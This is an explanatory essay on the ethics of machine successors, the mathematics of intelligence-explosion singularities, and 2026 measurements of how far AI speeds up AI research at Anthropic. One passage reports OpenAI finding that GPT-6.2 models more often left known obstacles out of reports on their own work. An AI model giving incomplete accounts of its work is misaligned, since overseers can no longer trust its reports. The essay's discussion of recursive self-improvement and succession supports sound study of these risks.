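Machine minds that spend nothing on music or friendship would need only a small growth advantage to become the majority. Suppose 99 percent of machine minds spend some of their resources on these things, and their numbers grow by 9 percent a year. The other 1 percent spend nothing on them and grow by 10 percent. After about 500 years the two groups are the same size, and after 1,000 years the first group is down to 1 percent of the total. If the same growth took a month instead of a year, the two groups would be the same size after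 42 years.

Jezos and bayeslord predict the opposite, that conscious minds will outcompete unconscious "zombie" intelligence, so nobody needs to worry about it. Consciousness may well have been useful to animals, but this doesn't show that machines will need it. Aircraft fly faster than birds without needing feathers. Bostrom's scenarios are only possibilities, but they are enough to make unrestricted competition a risky way to produce valuable successors. He argued that in some conditions the only remedy would be worldwide coordination to change which traits selection favors. Jezos and bayeslord reject top-down control and trust competition, so their method could eliminate the consciousness that their best moral argument depends on.

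Finally, living people have claims of their own. A hospital may not kill a patient to make room for two happier ones, even if total happiness would rise. Sutton seems to accept something like this, since he told Patel that change should be voluntary, not imposed. That condition would rule out any takeover that kills people or removes their power against their will. A majority vote wouldn't be enough, because a majority can't consent to death on behalf of everyone else.

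Humans could conceivably consent to being succeeded by machines. If every couple freely chose to have one child and otherwise to leave the future to machines, each generation would be half the size of the last. If the population started at 8.3 billion, the last humans would be born after about 33 generations, or some 825 years. Some people would still mourn the end of humanity, but nobody would have been killed. It would hardly count as consent, though, if couples stopped having children because machines had taken their jobs and driven up the price of land.

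### Joining the machines or making way for them

Much of the appeal of the successor view depends on being vague about who would be around afterwards. Sutton's conclusion covers both AI and enhanced humans, and Amii's *Richard Sutton’s AI Week Keynote* (2022) describes his goal to "create (or become)" beings of greater intelligence. Creating such beings and becoming one are very different for the people involved. A woman who chooses an implant that improves her memory expects to enjoy the result herself, but she would gain nothing if a company built a better mind and she died.

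Transhumanism, the movement for improving human abilities through technology, mostly means the first. Bostrom describes it as the view that current humanity need not be the endpoint, and the hope that people can reshape human nature in desirable ways. Musk, too, told the court that his implant company Neuralink aims at "AI-human symbiosis". Jezos and bayeslord contrast transhumanism with their own view, e/acc, which they say has no particular allegiance to biology. They compare a strict attachment to the human form with the old belief that the Sun goes round the Earth.

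That comparison doesn't work very well. Astronomers could show that the old belief was false, but a father who cares most about his own daughter isn't mistaken about her place in the universe. People can keep that kind of attachment while welcoming enhancement and giving rights to conscious machines. To welcome replacement, they would have to give it up, or at least let other concerns outweigh it.

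Most people don't seem ready to accept even enhancement. In a 2021 Pew Research Center survey of American adults, 56 percent thought the widespread use of brain chips to improve thinking would be bad for society, and 13 percent thought it would be good. In a 2025 poll of 2,000 American adults by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, 64 percent wanted no superhuman AI ever, or none until developers could prove it safe and controllable. Neither survey asked whether machines should replace people, so they give only indirect evidence of how many would agree.

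## 2026: the conditions for a true mathematical singularity

People can accept or refuse machine successors only if they have time to decide, and that depends on how AI progress speeds up. In the economists' growth equation, dA/dt = kA^p, capability (A) becomes infinite at a finite date whenever p is above 1. Ord, who works on AI governance at Oxford, argued in August 2026 that this makes a singularity seem easier to reach than it is. The equation allows only one kind of super-exponential growth, and it assumes that each improvement immediately helps produce the next. Without those assumptions, growth can keep speeding up forever and still be finite on every date.

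### Faster than exponential but never infinite

Ord begins by replacing A^p with any function of A:

dA/dt = f(A)

To find out whether A ever reaches infinity, he adds up the time the climb takes. Each small rise takes a time equal to its size divided by f(A), so the whole climb from the starting level A₀ takes:

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to infinity

The growth is singular if this total is finite and f(A) never falls to zero as A increases. For example, if f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, the total is 1, so A becomes infinite after one unit of time.

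With f(A) = A log A, the total has no limit, even though A log A rises faster than A. The solution is a double exponential, A = A₀^(e^t). Suppose A starts at 10 and time is scaled so that its number of zeros doubles every year. A reaches 100 after one year, 10,000 after two and 100 million after three. After ten years it is a 1 followed by 1,024 zeros. Its relative growth rate also doubles every year, but A is still finite after any finite number of years.

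This could happen if A were the number of AI researchers, and each researcher's contribution rose with the logarithm of the total because they learned a little from one another. Kurzweil suggested the same equation in 2003, partly because it avoided infinity. But it describes a very narrow case, since raising A to the power of 1.001 is enough to make growth singular, and a little duplicated work could make it slower than exponential. Ord says this kind of growth would be just an interesting footnote if improvements fed back immediately.

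### Generation time and the singularity theorem

In practice, self-improvement happens in steps, each lasting one generation time. Ord compares this with a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to get back, so the howl grows in steps of that length. These steps are short enough that a smooth curve describes the howl well. AI systems take much longer to produce a successor. The training run alone can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026).

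Steps of that length change the result. If f(A) = A² again, but the laboratory adds A² only at the end of each turn, capability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. The smooth curve reaches infinity at the end of the first turn, when the stepped one has only reached 2. The stepped curve still grows extremely fast, but a finite number of finite gains, however large, can't add up to infinity.

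A singularity therefore needs infinitely many turns in a finite time. Let Tₙ be the generation time of turn n, and ΔAₙ the capability gained in it. Ord's theorem is that A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if:

Σ Tₙ is finite, and Σ ΔAₙ is infinite

A true mathematical singularity requires the generation times to add up to a finite number and the gains to add up to infinity. Ord calls the first condition the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many ever-shorter steps. Both conditions are necessary because if the times add up to infinity, only finitely many generations fit before any given date, and if the gains add up to a finite number, capability never passes a finite limit. Together they are sufficient, because all the generations finish by a fixed date and capability passes every finite level before then.

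Solomonoff's sum, in which each turn doubles capability and takes half as long as the last, meets both conditions. If the first turn takes six months, capability becomes infinite after 12. The table compares this with a version in which no turn can take less than one month:

| Turn | Capability after it | Months elapsed, no minimum | Months elapsed, one-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
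| 2 | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 8 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 11.25 | 11.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 11.63 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 11.99 | 17.5 |
| 20 | about 1 million | just under 12 | 27.5 |

With the minimum, growth settles at one doubling a month, or about 4,100-fold a year. Capability passes 65,000 within two years and 260 million within three, but never becomes infinite. The two columns are identical for the first ten and a half months.

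Larger gains can't make up for turns that shorten too slowly. If turn n takes 6/n months (6, 3, 2, 1.5 and so on), the total time grows without limit, and there is no singularity even if every turn multiplies A by 2^A. If turn n takes 6/n^1.01 months, only slightly less, infinitely many turns fit into about 50 years. There is then a singularity even if turn n adds only 1/n to capability.

Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time. Suppose every generation takes six months and squares capability, taking it from 2 to 4, then 16, then 256. Capability doubles once in the first generation, twice in the second and four times in the third, so the average doubling time falls from 6 months to 3 to 1.5. The example that reached infinity after a year had the same doubling times, but here capability is finite on every date because the generations never get shorter.

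Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, reach a similar result with different mathematics. They use the economists' equation but add a fixed delay before each improvement adds to the research workforce. Any fixed delay, however short, removes the singularity. With a return to research of about 1.39 and an initial doubling time of about four and a half months, their model reaches infinity in about 17 months without a delay. With a three-month delay, growth eventually becomes doubly exponential, and the logarithm of A doubles about every 6.4 months. At that pace, a thousandfold gain becomes a millionfold gain about six months later, and a trillionfold gain about six months after that. The proof assumes that all the feedback is delayed, so it doesn't cover a system in which some improvements help immediately.

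### How short a turn could become

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some improvement loops are already very short. An AI can take just seconds to rewrite the software that directs its work, but developing a better way of training models takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print today's best chips could take decades. The quickest loops change only a small part of the system, however, and Ord expects them to run out of improvements unless the model itself gets better.

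Genewein and colleagues describe another fairly quick loop in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report from June 2026. An AI can save proofs, software tools and notes that it or other systems later reuse, which can make a system more capable without a new training run. They add that such loops might stall because nobody knows how to judge, quickly and reliably, whether a change has improved general abilities beyond the human level. Chan and colleagues suggest that developers could keep improving the same model after its main training run, but say it is unclear how far this can go.

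Turns must have some minimum length, if only because a single step of computation takes time. The theorem rules out a singularity whether that minimum is one second or one month. In the halving example, a one-second minimum would take effect only after 24 turns, when capability was nearly 17 million times its starting level. Capability would then double every second without ever becoming singular. In practice, how short a turn can get matters much more than whether it can reach zero, but Ord has no measurements of the minimum.

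### The same progress on different scales

All these results depend on what A measures. Progress that is exponential on one scale is linear on the logarithm of that scale, as with chess ratings. AI progress can therefore be super-exponential on one reasonable scale but not on another.

Ord shows that singularities are less sensitive to this choice. If A goes to infinity, so does its logarithm, and on the same date. The exception is a scale with a maximum. Suppose an AI makes mistakes at random, on average once every M hours. Its chance of completing a one-hour task without a mistake is e^(−1/M):

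| Average time between failures | One-hour tasks completed without a mistake |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 37% |
| 10 hours | 90% |
| 100 hours | 99% |
| 1,000 hours | 99.9% |
| infinite | 100% |

The time between failures could reach infinity next year without anything strange happening, if the AI stopped making mistakes on those tasks. Physicists call this kind of infinity, which comes from the way people measure something, a coordinate singularity. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 equations become infinite at the edge of a black hole, and physicists took decades to establish that this was only an effect of his coordinates.

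Ord applies the same reasoning to the evaluation group METR's time horizon, a popular measure of AI progress. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, such as 50 percent. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on that kind of task at any length. A system could write routine software for years without a mistake and still need thousands of examples to learn what a person picks up from three. A longer time horizon doesn't necessarily shorten the generation time either. So extrapolating a curve of time horizons to infinity in 2029, for example, isn't the same as forecasting a singularity that year.

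Infinite software efficiency in the economists' equation wouldn't mean unlimited ability either. Much recent progress has come from training on tasks whose answers a program can check, and Ord doubts that more computing power alone would make today's systems good at other tasks.

### Phases and ceilings

If generation times do have a minimum, Ord thinks an intelligence explosion might go through four phases:

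1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at human speed.
2. AI does more and more of the work, the turns get shorter, and the growth rate rises.
3. The turns can't get any shorter. If each one still multiplies capability by the same factor, growth is exponential again, but at machine speed.
4. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

If each turn doubles capability and the length of a turn falls from a year to a month, capability grows twofold a year in the human-speed phase and about 4,100-fold a year in the machine-speed phase. Growth is super-exponential only in the phase between them. If each turn instead adds a fixed amount, growth in the machine-speed phase is linear.

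The ceiling could come from several places:

- Intelligence itself has limits. Even a perfect reasoner has to do experiments, and can't predict a chaotic system very far ahead.
- Resources are limited. The Sun is one of about 200 billion stars in the galaxy, and spreading to others would be slow.
- The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows.
- The best possible neural network, the type of program behind today's AI, may be far below what another design could do with the same chips.
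- Training data may be missing for some skills, especially those that people can't easily put into words.
- The AI that starts the process may have flaws that stop it early.

An intelligence explosion could stop at a ceiling below the limits of intelligence itself, although discussions of superintelligence often assume it would not. The resulting machines could then be far from perfect reasoners, and two explosions that began with different systems could end at very different levels. A ceiling may also be temporary. In Burtsev (2026), *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, the self-improvement loop amplifies itself only until the remaining improvements become too hard to find. A major scientific advance could then restart it.

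Genewein and colleagues also expect growth to follow an S-shaped curve, but they are less specific about the phases. They think recursive self-improvement could explode, taper off quickly or do anything in between, and that there is no precedent on which to base a forecast. They note that people now use "Singularity" for any rapid AI takeoff, whether or not its growth is singular. They define a true singularity as hyperbolic growth, the kind the economists' equation gives when p is above 1. This definition is slightly too narrow, because growth with f(A) = A(log A)² also reaches infinity at a finite date without being hyperbolic.

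### Fast enough to overwhelm institutions

Progress may be unmanageable even if it never becomes infinite, and Ord accepts that even a constant tenfold speed-up could be dangerous. Ordinary exponential growth can also be enormous. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which combines more chips, better chips and better software, grows about tenfold a year. If that continued for ten more years, effective computing power would be 10 billion times greater. For every copy of an AI that can run today, 10 billion could run then, which is more than the number of people alive.

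Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as years of AI progress compressed into months or less, which doesn't require progress to become infinitely fast. They estimate that if the return to research stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation, with no other bottlenecks, progress would become ten times faster than today within about a year and a half. They worry most about fields where a threat can spread faster than people can respond. For example, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one patient at a time.

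A parliament that takes two years to pass a law would face the same problem. If AI progress became ten times faster, the law would arrive after twenty years' worth of change at the earlier pace. It would make little difference to the lawmakers whether the growth was hyperbolic.

### What a finite record can show

Nobody could tell from a short record whether growth was heading for infinity, because the conditions for a singularity depend on the whole future of the curve. Slow growth now could give way to faster growth later, or the reverse. Ord gives the example of capability that grows by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after. If the pattern continued, capability would rise about 310-fold in a year but would never become infinite, though someone familiar with the economists' equation might take those first three months for the start of a singularity.

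It is also hard to tell whether AI is causing the growth. Burtsev argues that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that the loop is amplifying itself. A company that spends ten times as much on chips may progress quickly even if each improvement helps the next one less. A loop that has just begun to amplify itself may look like ordinary progress for several turns, especially if the turns are long.

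Li and colleagues calculated how long it would take to detect acceleration under very favourable conditions. Their imaginary observer sees every improvement as it happens and knows the starting pace exactly. The observer has to distinguish steady exponential growth from one particular accelerating curve, with at most a 5 percent chance of error either way. The model has no delay, so the accelerating curve reaches infinity.

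| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average time until the observer can decide | Average time left before infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Doubles capability | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |

Li and colleagues offer these figures as illustrations, not forecasts, but the figures show that if progress comes in a few large jumps, even a perfect observer may notice the acceleration only near the end. A real observer would also have to work out the starting pace and decide what counts as an improvement. The test couldn't distinguish a singular curve from one that follows it closely for a year and then slows because the turns can't get any shorter.

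Ord therefore suggests that governments consider requiring AI companies to report their generation times, especially for a model's main training run and its later training on tasks with checkable answers. If those times fell from six months to three and then stayed there, that would be good evidence against a singularity, even though capability would be rising faster than ever.

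## 2026: measuring how far AI speeds up AI research

The reports Ord proposed would show directly whether the self-improvement loop is getting shorter. Without them, people have to rely on public measures of what AI models can do, figures the companies choose to publish, and an assessment METR carried out inside one company, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

### Time horizons

To work out a time horizon, METR first pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mainly in software, and records how long each one takes them. It then gives the same tasks to an AI model. Models usually manage most of the short tasks and few of the long ones, so METR fits a curve to the results:

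P = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

P is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and b sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, P is one half, so H is the 50 percent time horizon.

METR wanted a scale that would stay useful as models improved. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that models soon get nearly everything right on an ordinary test, and scores on the harder test that replaces it aren't comparable with the old ones. Measuring tasks by how long they take people lets one chart cover both very weak and very strong models. The tasks in METR's first version ranged from small steps that take a software developer 1 to 30 seconds to research problems that take an expert eight hours.

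The 50 percent figure says little about reliability. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, but an 80 percent horizon of only 27 minutes. Those two numbers fix the curve, with b at about 0.58:

| How long the task takes a person | Chance that Opus 4.5 succeeds, on the curve |
|---|---|
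| 7 seconds | 99% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

The first row stretches the curve a long way, but it gives an idea of how much checking such a model still needed.

In METR's January 2026 update, Time Horizon 1.1, the 50 percent horizon rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (2023) to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025) and 320 minutes for Opus 4.5. The last figure is higher than The Decoder's because METR changed the tasks. The horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 (3.6-fold growth a year), but every 89 days since 2024 (17-fold). A correction in March cut the recent values by up to 20 percent, and later estimates put the doubling time at about four months, or eightfold growth a year.

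By May 2026, METR could say only that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and it called any figure above that unreliable with its current tasks. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) had already noted that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less and that the best models could do many of them. The January update raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. With only 31 tasks, chance alone can easily move the score of a model that passes half of them by nine percentage points. On a curve as flat as the one for Opus 4.5, that changes the horizon by nearly a factor of two. Once a model passes most of even the longest tasks, its horizon is longer than any of them, and the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

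### The capability index

Epoch AI's capability index combines the results of many tests into one score per model. Few models have taken all the same tests, so Epoch estimates the ability of the models and the difficulty of the tests together:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty, and a is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A computer searches for the values that best match all the known scores. Two models with no test in common can still be compared if other models link their tests, much as shared opponents let us compare chess players who have never played each other.

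GPT-4 scores about 126 on this scale, GPT-5 scores 150, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scores 167. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares four measures of progress with a straight line that starts in 2023. Three, including the index and METR's time horizon, show strong evidence of a speed-up. Two lines fit best, one for reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. The line for reasoning models starts higher and is two to three times as steep. Several other curves fit almost as well, so Epoch can't give a precise growth rate.

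This acceleration is real, but it is weak evidence for a loop because it has a more ordinary explanation, which is that people found a better way to train models. After that, the best public score rose at a fairly steady 14 to 16 points a year through September 2026. As of that month, the public index alone showed one speed-up, in 2024, and no second one.

A point on the index is also hard to interpret. As with chess ratings, when the index rises in a straight line, the odds of success on any one test grow exponentially. "Twice as fast" on this scale means twice as many points a year, which doesn't necessarily mean twice as many discoveries.

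### What the companies count

The companies' own figures address the question more directly, because they count research work rather than test scores. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, has the best-known figures. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic merged into its software in May, and the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

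The 80 percent figure can't show a speed-up by itself. If engineers dictated every line to Claude, its share would be 100 percent, but the work might go no faster. The eightfold figure is better, but Anthropic calls it "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain because it measures quantity, not quality. Tom's Hardware adds that nobody has audited the numbers, which came out days after the company filed to go public. It also mentions a more direct test, in which each new model tries to make the same training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code run roughly three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. This is a clear gain on a real part of AI research, though AI is unusually well suited to tasks whose results can be timed.

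Thomas Kwa of METR tried to estimate how much an eightfold increase in code raises research output. Kwa (2026) assumes that a line of code is as useful and concise as it was before 2025. Under that assumption, a researcher's total output more than doubles in every standard economic model he tried. In the simplest models, coding makes up a fixed share of research, and eight times the code multiplies output by 8 to the power of that share. A share of one third gives exactly 2. The estimate's weak point is the assumption about the usefulness and concision of code, which Anthropic itself doubts. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion, and he notes that Claude checked his mathematics but no second person did.

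In September 2026, Anthropic published a measure that seems closer to the feedback loop of AI improving AI: the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads," meaning that Claude does the work from end to end while people supervise. That share rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. The rise is large, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The share is also hard to convert into speed. If the work that Claude leads used to take 26 percent of everyone's time and now took none, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be smaller, because supervision takes time, or larger, because Claude also helps with the other 74 percent.

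OpenAI announced in the same month that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defined as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction. People still set the research priorities. According to Help Net Security, more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours needed a person to step in. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028.

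*GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is OpenAI's safety document for two models it launched on 17 November. According to the main ratings, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra is the first publicly released OpenAI model to meet the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement, while GPT-6.2 Sol does not meet it.

The High level is further from runaway progress than its name suggests. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's rules, a model reached High if it helped as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. Critical, the level above, required either a superhuman AI research scientist or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI also found that both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they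 reported on their work. In an automated laboratory, such omissions could waste much of the time the models save.

### The doubts in September

In September 2026, it was reasonable to think that all this help might leave the overall pace of progress largely unchanged. The writer Ramez Naam argued that results on OpenAI's real research tasks were flat, which is hard to reconcile with an intelligence explosion. The economist Tom Cunningham and his co-authors had modelled how AI's help feeds back into AI research, and concluded that the feedback wasn't yet strong enough to sustain itself. METR published a note on their paper in July.

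Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about its own research. The company has set a warning threshold at the point where AI lets it make two years of progress in one. In its August Risk Report, it wrote that research was significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic had become less sure of this because models were scoring too high on its most concrete tests for those tests to show further gains.

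The private version of the same report was less reassuring. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), it gave a central estimate just below 2 and included a remark that the true figure was plausibly above 2. METR calculated from the private numbers that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. "Less than 2" was a poor summary of that figure, given how uncertain the estimate was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

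### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal records of test scores, training methods, computing power, headcount and AI use. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic didn't pay METR, but it did provide free use of its models.

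Before seeing the internal evidence, METR would have been surprised by a large acceleration. Improvements tend to get harder to find, and progress depends heavily on computing power, so a faster pace would normally require much more of some other input. Afterward, most of the staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They still disagreed, and wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

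The main public evidence on how far AI speeds up AI research is Anthropic's own version of Epoch's capability index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

This result depends partly on METR's scores for three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that Anthropic's document for its Haiku 5.5 model had put the acceleration at 1.7, and that METR's estimate is higher because it includes the newer models. Outsiders who can test only public models may therefore see a change in pace months late, or not at all.

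METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. It thinks that factors other than AI played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, but that AI was responsible for most of it by October 2026, perhaps 80 percent, a figure it calls substantially uncertain. On the simplest reading, if the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase and other factors for 0.2.

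The timing supports a large role for AI. Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the line gets steeper around the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. Employees also told METR that AI had greatly sped up work in their areas. One described finding promising directions only because people could give Claude ten ideas and see which worked.

Most of the gain came from AI that assists researchers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI working alone could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers saw "signs of life".

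METR also looked for anything that might soon slow progress, and saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power, for either training or experiments, over the next 12 months. But its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information, and it is not confident in this conclusion. That caution seems right, because the economists' main argument against a software explosion is about how much computing power experiments need, and eleven weeks without an obvious shortage is not enough to settle that question.

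### How far to trust the estimate

Readers can't check the central judgement because Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR accepts that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal. Partway through the work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team received a job offer from Anthropic during the work and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's contributions.

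The public evidence alone supports a wider range of answers. Rodriguez reports that METR's estimates ran from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the index, although nearly all were close to 2. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR's two possible explanations are that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or that its models are less closely tuned to the tests than its rivals' models. If the first is right, and Anthropic's true earlier pace was 18 points a year rather than 14, a new pace of 27 is only 1.5 times as fast.

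Ord also arrived at 1.4, using a different method that Rodriguez describes. Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and larger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. A straight line through scores from before and after such a jump is steeper than the underlying trend. The old trend was 14 points a year, and 1.4 times that is about 20 points, so a jump of roughly 7 would account for the rest of the year's gain. This doesn't contradict METR's finding on computing power, because a company can increase the size of its training runs at a steady rate over several years and still make one large increase in a particular year.

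Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the index is not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic left in. That is a fair defence of METR, but it means readers would have to rely more on evidence they can't see. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to check the result with public data. He expected to cast doubt on it but ended up convinced.

Another difficulty is that the index covers well-specified tasks, which a program or another AI can grade. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, report METR's warning that progress on "messy" tasks may not have sped up as much. Companies can train AI directly on gradable tasks, so one would expect the fastest gains there. The index could also understate the speedup. Rodriguez notes that improvement in models' scores on mathematics tests has hardly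 sped up, even though AI has begun to solve famous open problems.

Staff opinion adds very little evidence. In informal polls on Slack, employees who used the strongest internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR considers these answers very weak evidence because people gave them little thought and because individual productivity is different from the pace of the whole company. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and its framing. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20 percent faster when it had made them 19 percent slower.

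In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asks for basic details about a smaller claimed gain, such as what the question was and how long people spent answering it. Still, a twelvefold gain for individuals could be consistent with a doubled pace of progress. In the economists' growth equation, multiplying research effort by 12 doubles the pace if λ is about 0.28, which is within the range of earlier estimates.

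Anthropic mostly accepted the assessment. Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, although it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. In his post, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them by saying that explaining what drives the speed-up would show others how to go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including how it measured up to its own rules.

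*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic's warning line had already been crossed. Anthropic seems to have agreed by the start of December. Rodriguez reports that the company says in its latest share-sale filing that it has crossed the line, based on the current pace and on what it expects from its next models, and is evaluating the implications. Admitting this in a filing is riskier than in a blog post, since a company that misleads investors can be sued, but it is still the company's own judgement about its own data.

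The result also conflicts with an older guess about how the two public measures relate. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, predicted that AI would double the speed of research at companies when models had time horizons of about six months, which it projected for early 2028. If METR is right, the doubling came more than a year sooner. Nobody knows what time horizon the unreleased models had, but the discrepancy is a good reason not to infer research speed from time horizons.

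### Why a doubled pace is not yet a self-sustaining loop

A tool can double the speed of research without causing further acceleration. If every biologist got a microscope that halved the time an experiment takes, biology would go twice as fast and then stay at that speed. For acceleration to sustain itself, the faster research must produce models that speed up research again, which requires a return to research above 1 after allowing for bottlenecks.

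The table shows three laboratories that have each just doubled their pace, from 7 to 14 index points per half-year. In the first, later models help research no more than the current one does. In the second, each new model adds half as much speed as the one before. In the third, each new model multiplies the pace by one and a half.

| Half-year | Points gained, no further speed-up | Points gained, shrinking speed-ups | Points gained, growing speed-ups |
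|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| 2 | 14 | 17.5 | 21 |
| 3 | 14 | 19.3 | 31.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 20.1 | 47.3 |

The second laboratory never gets beyond three times its old pace, while the third could be in a self-sustaining loop. But over the first year the three laboratories average 2, 2.25 and 2.5 times their old pace, all within METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8. We therefore can't tell from a single year of index scores which kind of laboratory Anthropic is. One reason METR gives for why its estimate may be too low is that there are signs some growth rates have recently risen further. If those signs hold up, they would count against the first column.

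Rodriguez describes what might happen if the pace of progress keeps doubling, so that two years of progress takes six months, then three months, then six weeks. But one observed doubling, which people helped to start, doesn't show that a second will follow.

Even the third column wouldn't prove the case by itself, since a company could produce the same numbers by buying chips faster and hiring more people. METR ruled out *faster* growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It didn't find that progress would continue if computing power stopped growing, and Anthropic's was still growing. The most direct test would be to keep chips and staff fixed. If models still improved faster and faster, their own contributions would have to be responsible.

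A company is unlikely to freeze its spending for an experiment, but it could run a smaller one by giving the newest model to a random half of its research projects and the previous model to the rest, then comparing how much each half discovers. Repeating this over three or four model generations would show how much each new model speeds up research. If the gains held steady or grew with no extra chips per project, that would be strong evidence for a feedback loop. If they shrank while Claude's share of the work rose from 26 percent to 60 or 70 percent, that would suggest something other than labour was holding research back.

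Generation times would help too. The three unreleased Anthropic models finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October. These dates don't establish that a new generation arrives every month or two, because a laboratory can train several models at once, and a model that finishes in September may have had no help from the one that finished in July. The later model counts as a turn of the loop only if the earlier one did some of the work on it.

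## Late 2026: claims that it has begun, and forecasts of when

When METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled, the heads of several AI companies were already saying that the singularity, or something close to it, had begun.

On 23 February 2025, Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI and Google, wrote, "We are on the event horizon of the singularity." Klainerman quotes this alongside a line from Sam Altman's essay *The Gentle Singularity*, published that June: "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole beyond which nothing can return. Someone falling into a very large black hole would notice nothing special when crossing it. The metaphor therefore lets a speaker claim that the decisive event has happened while daily life goes on as usual, which makes the claim very hard to refute.

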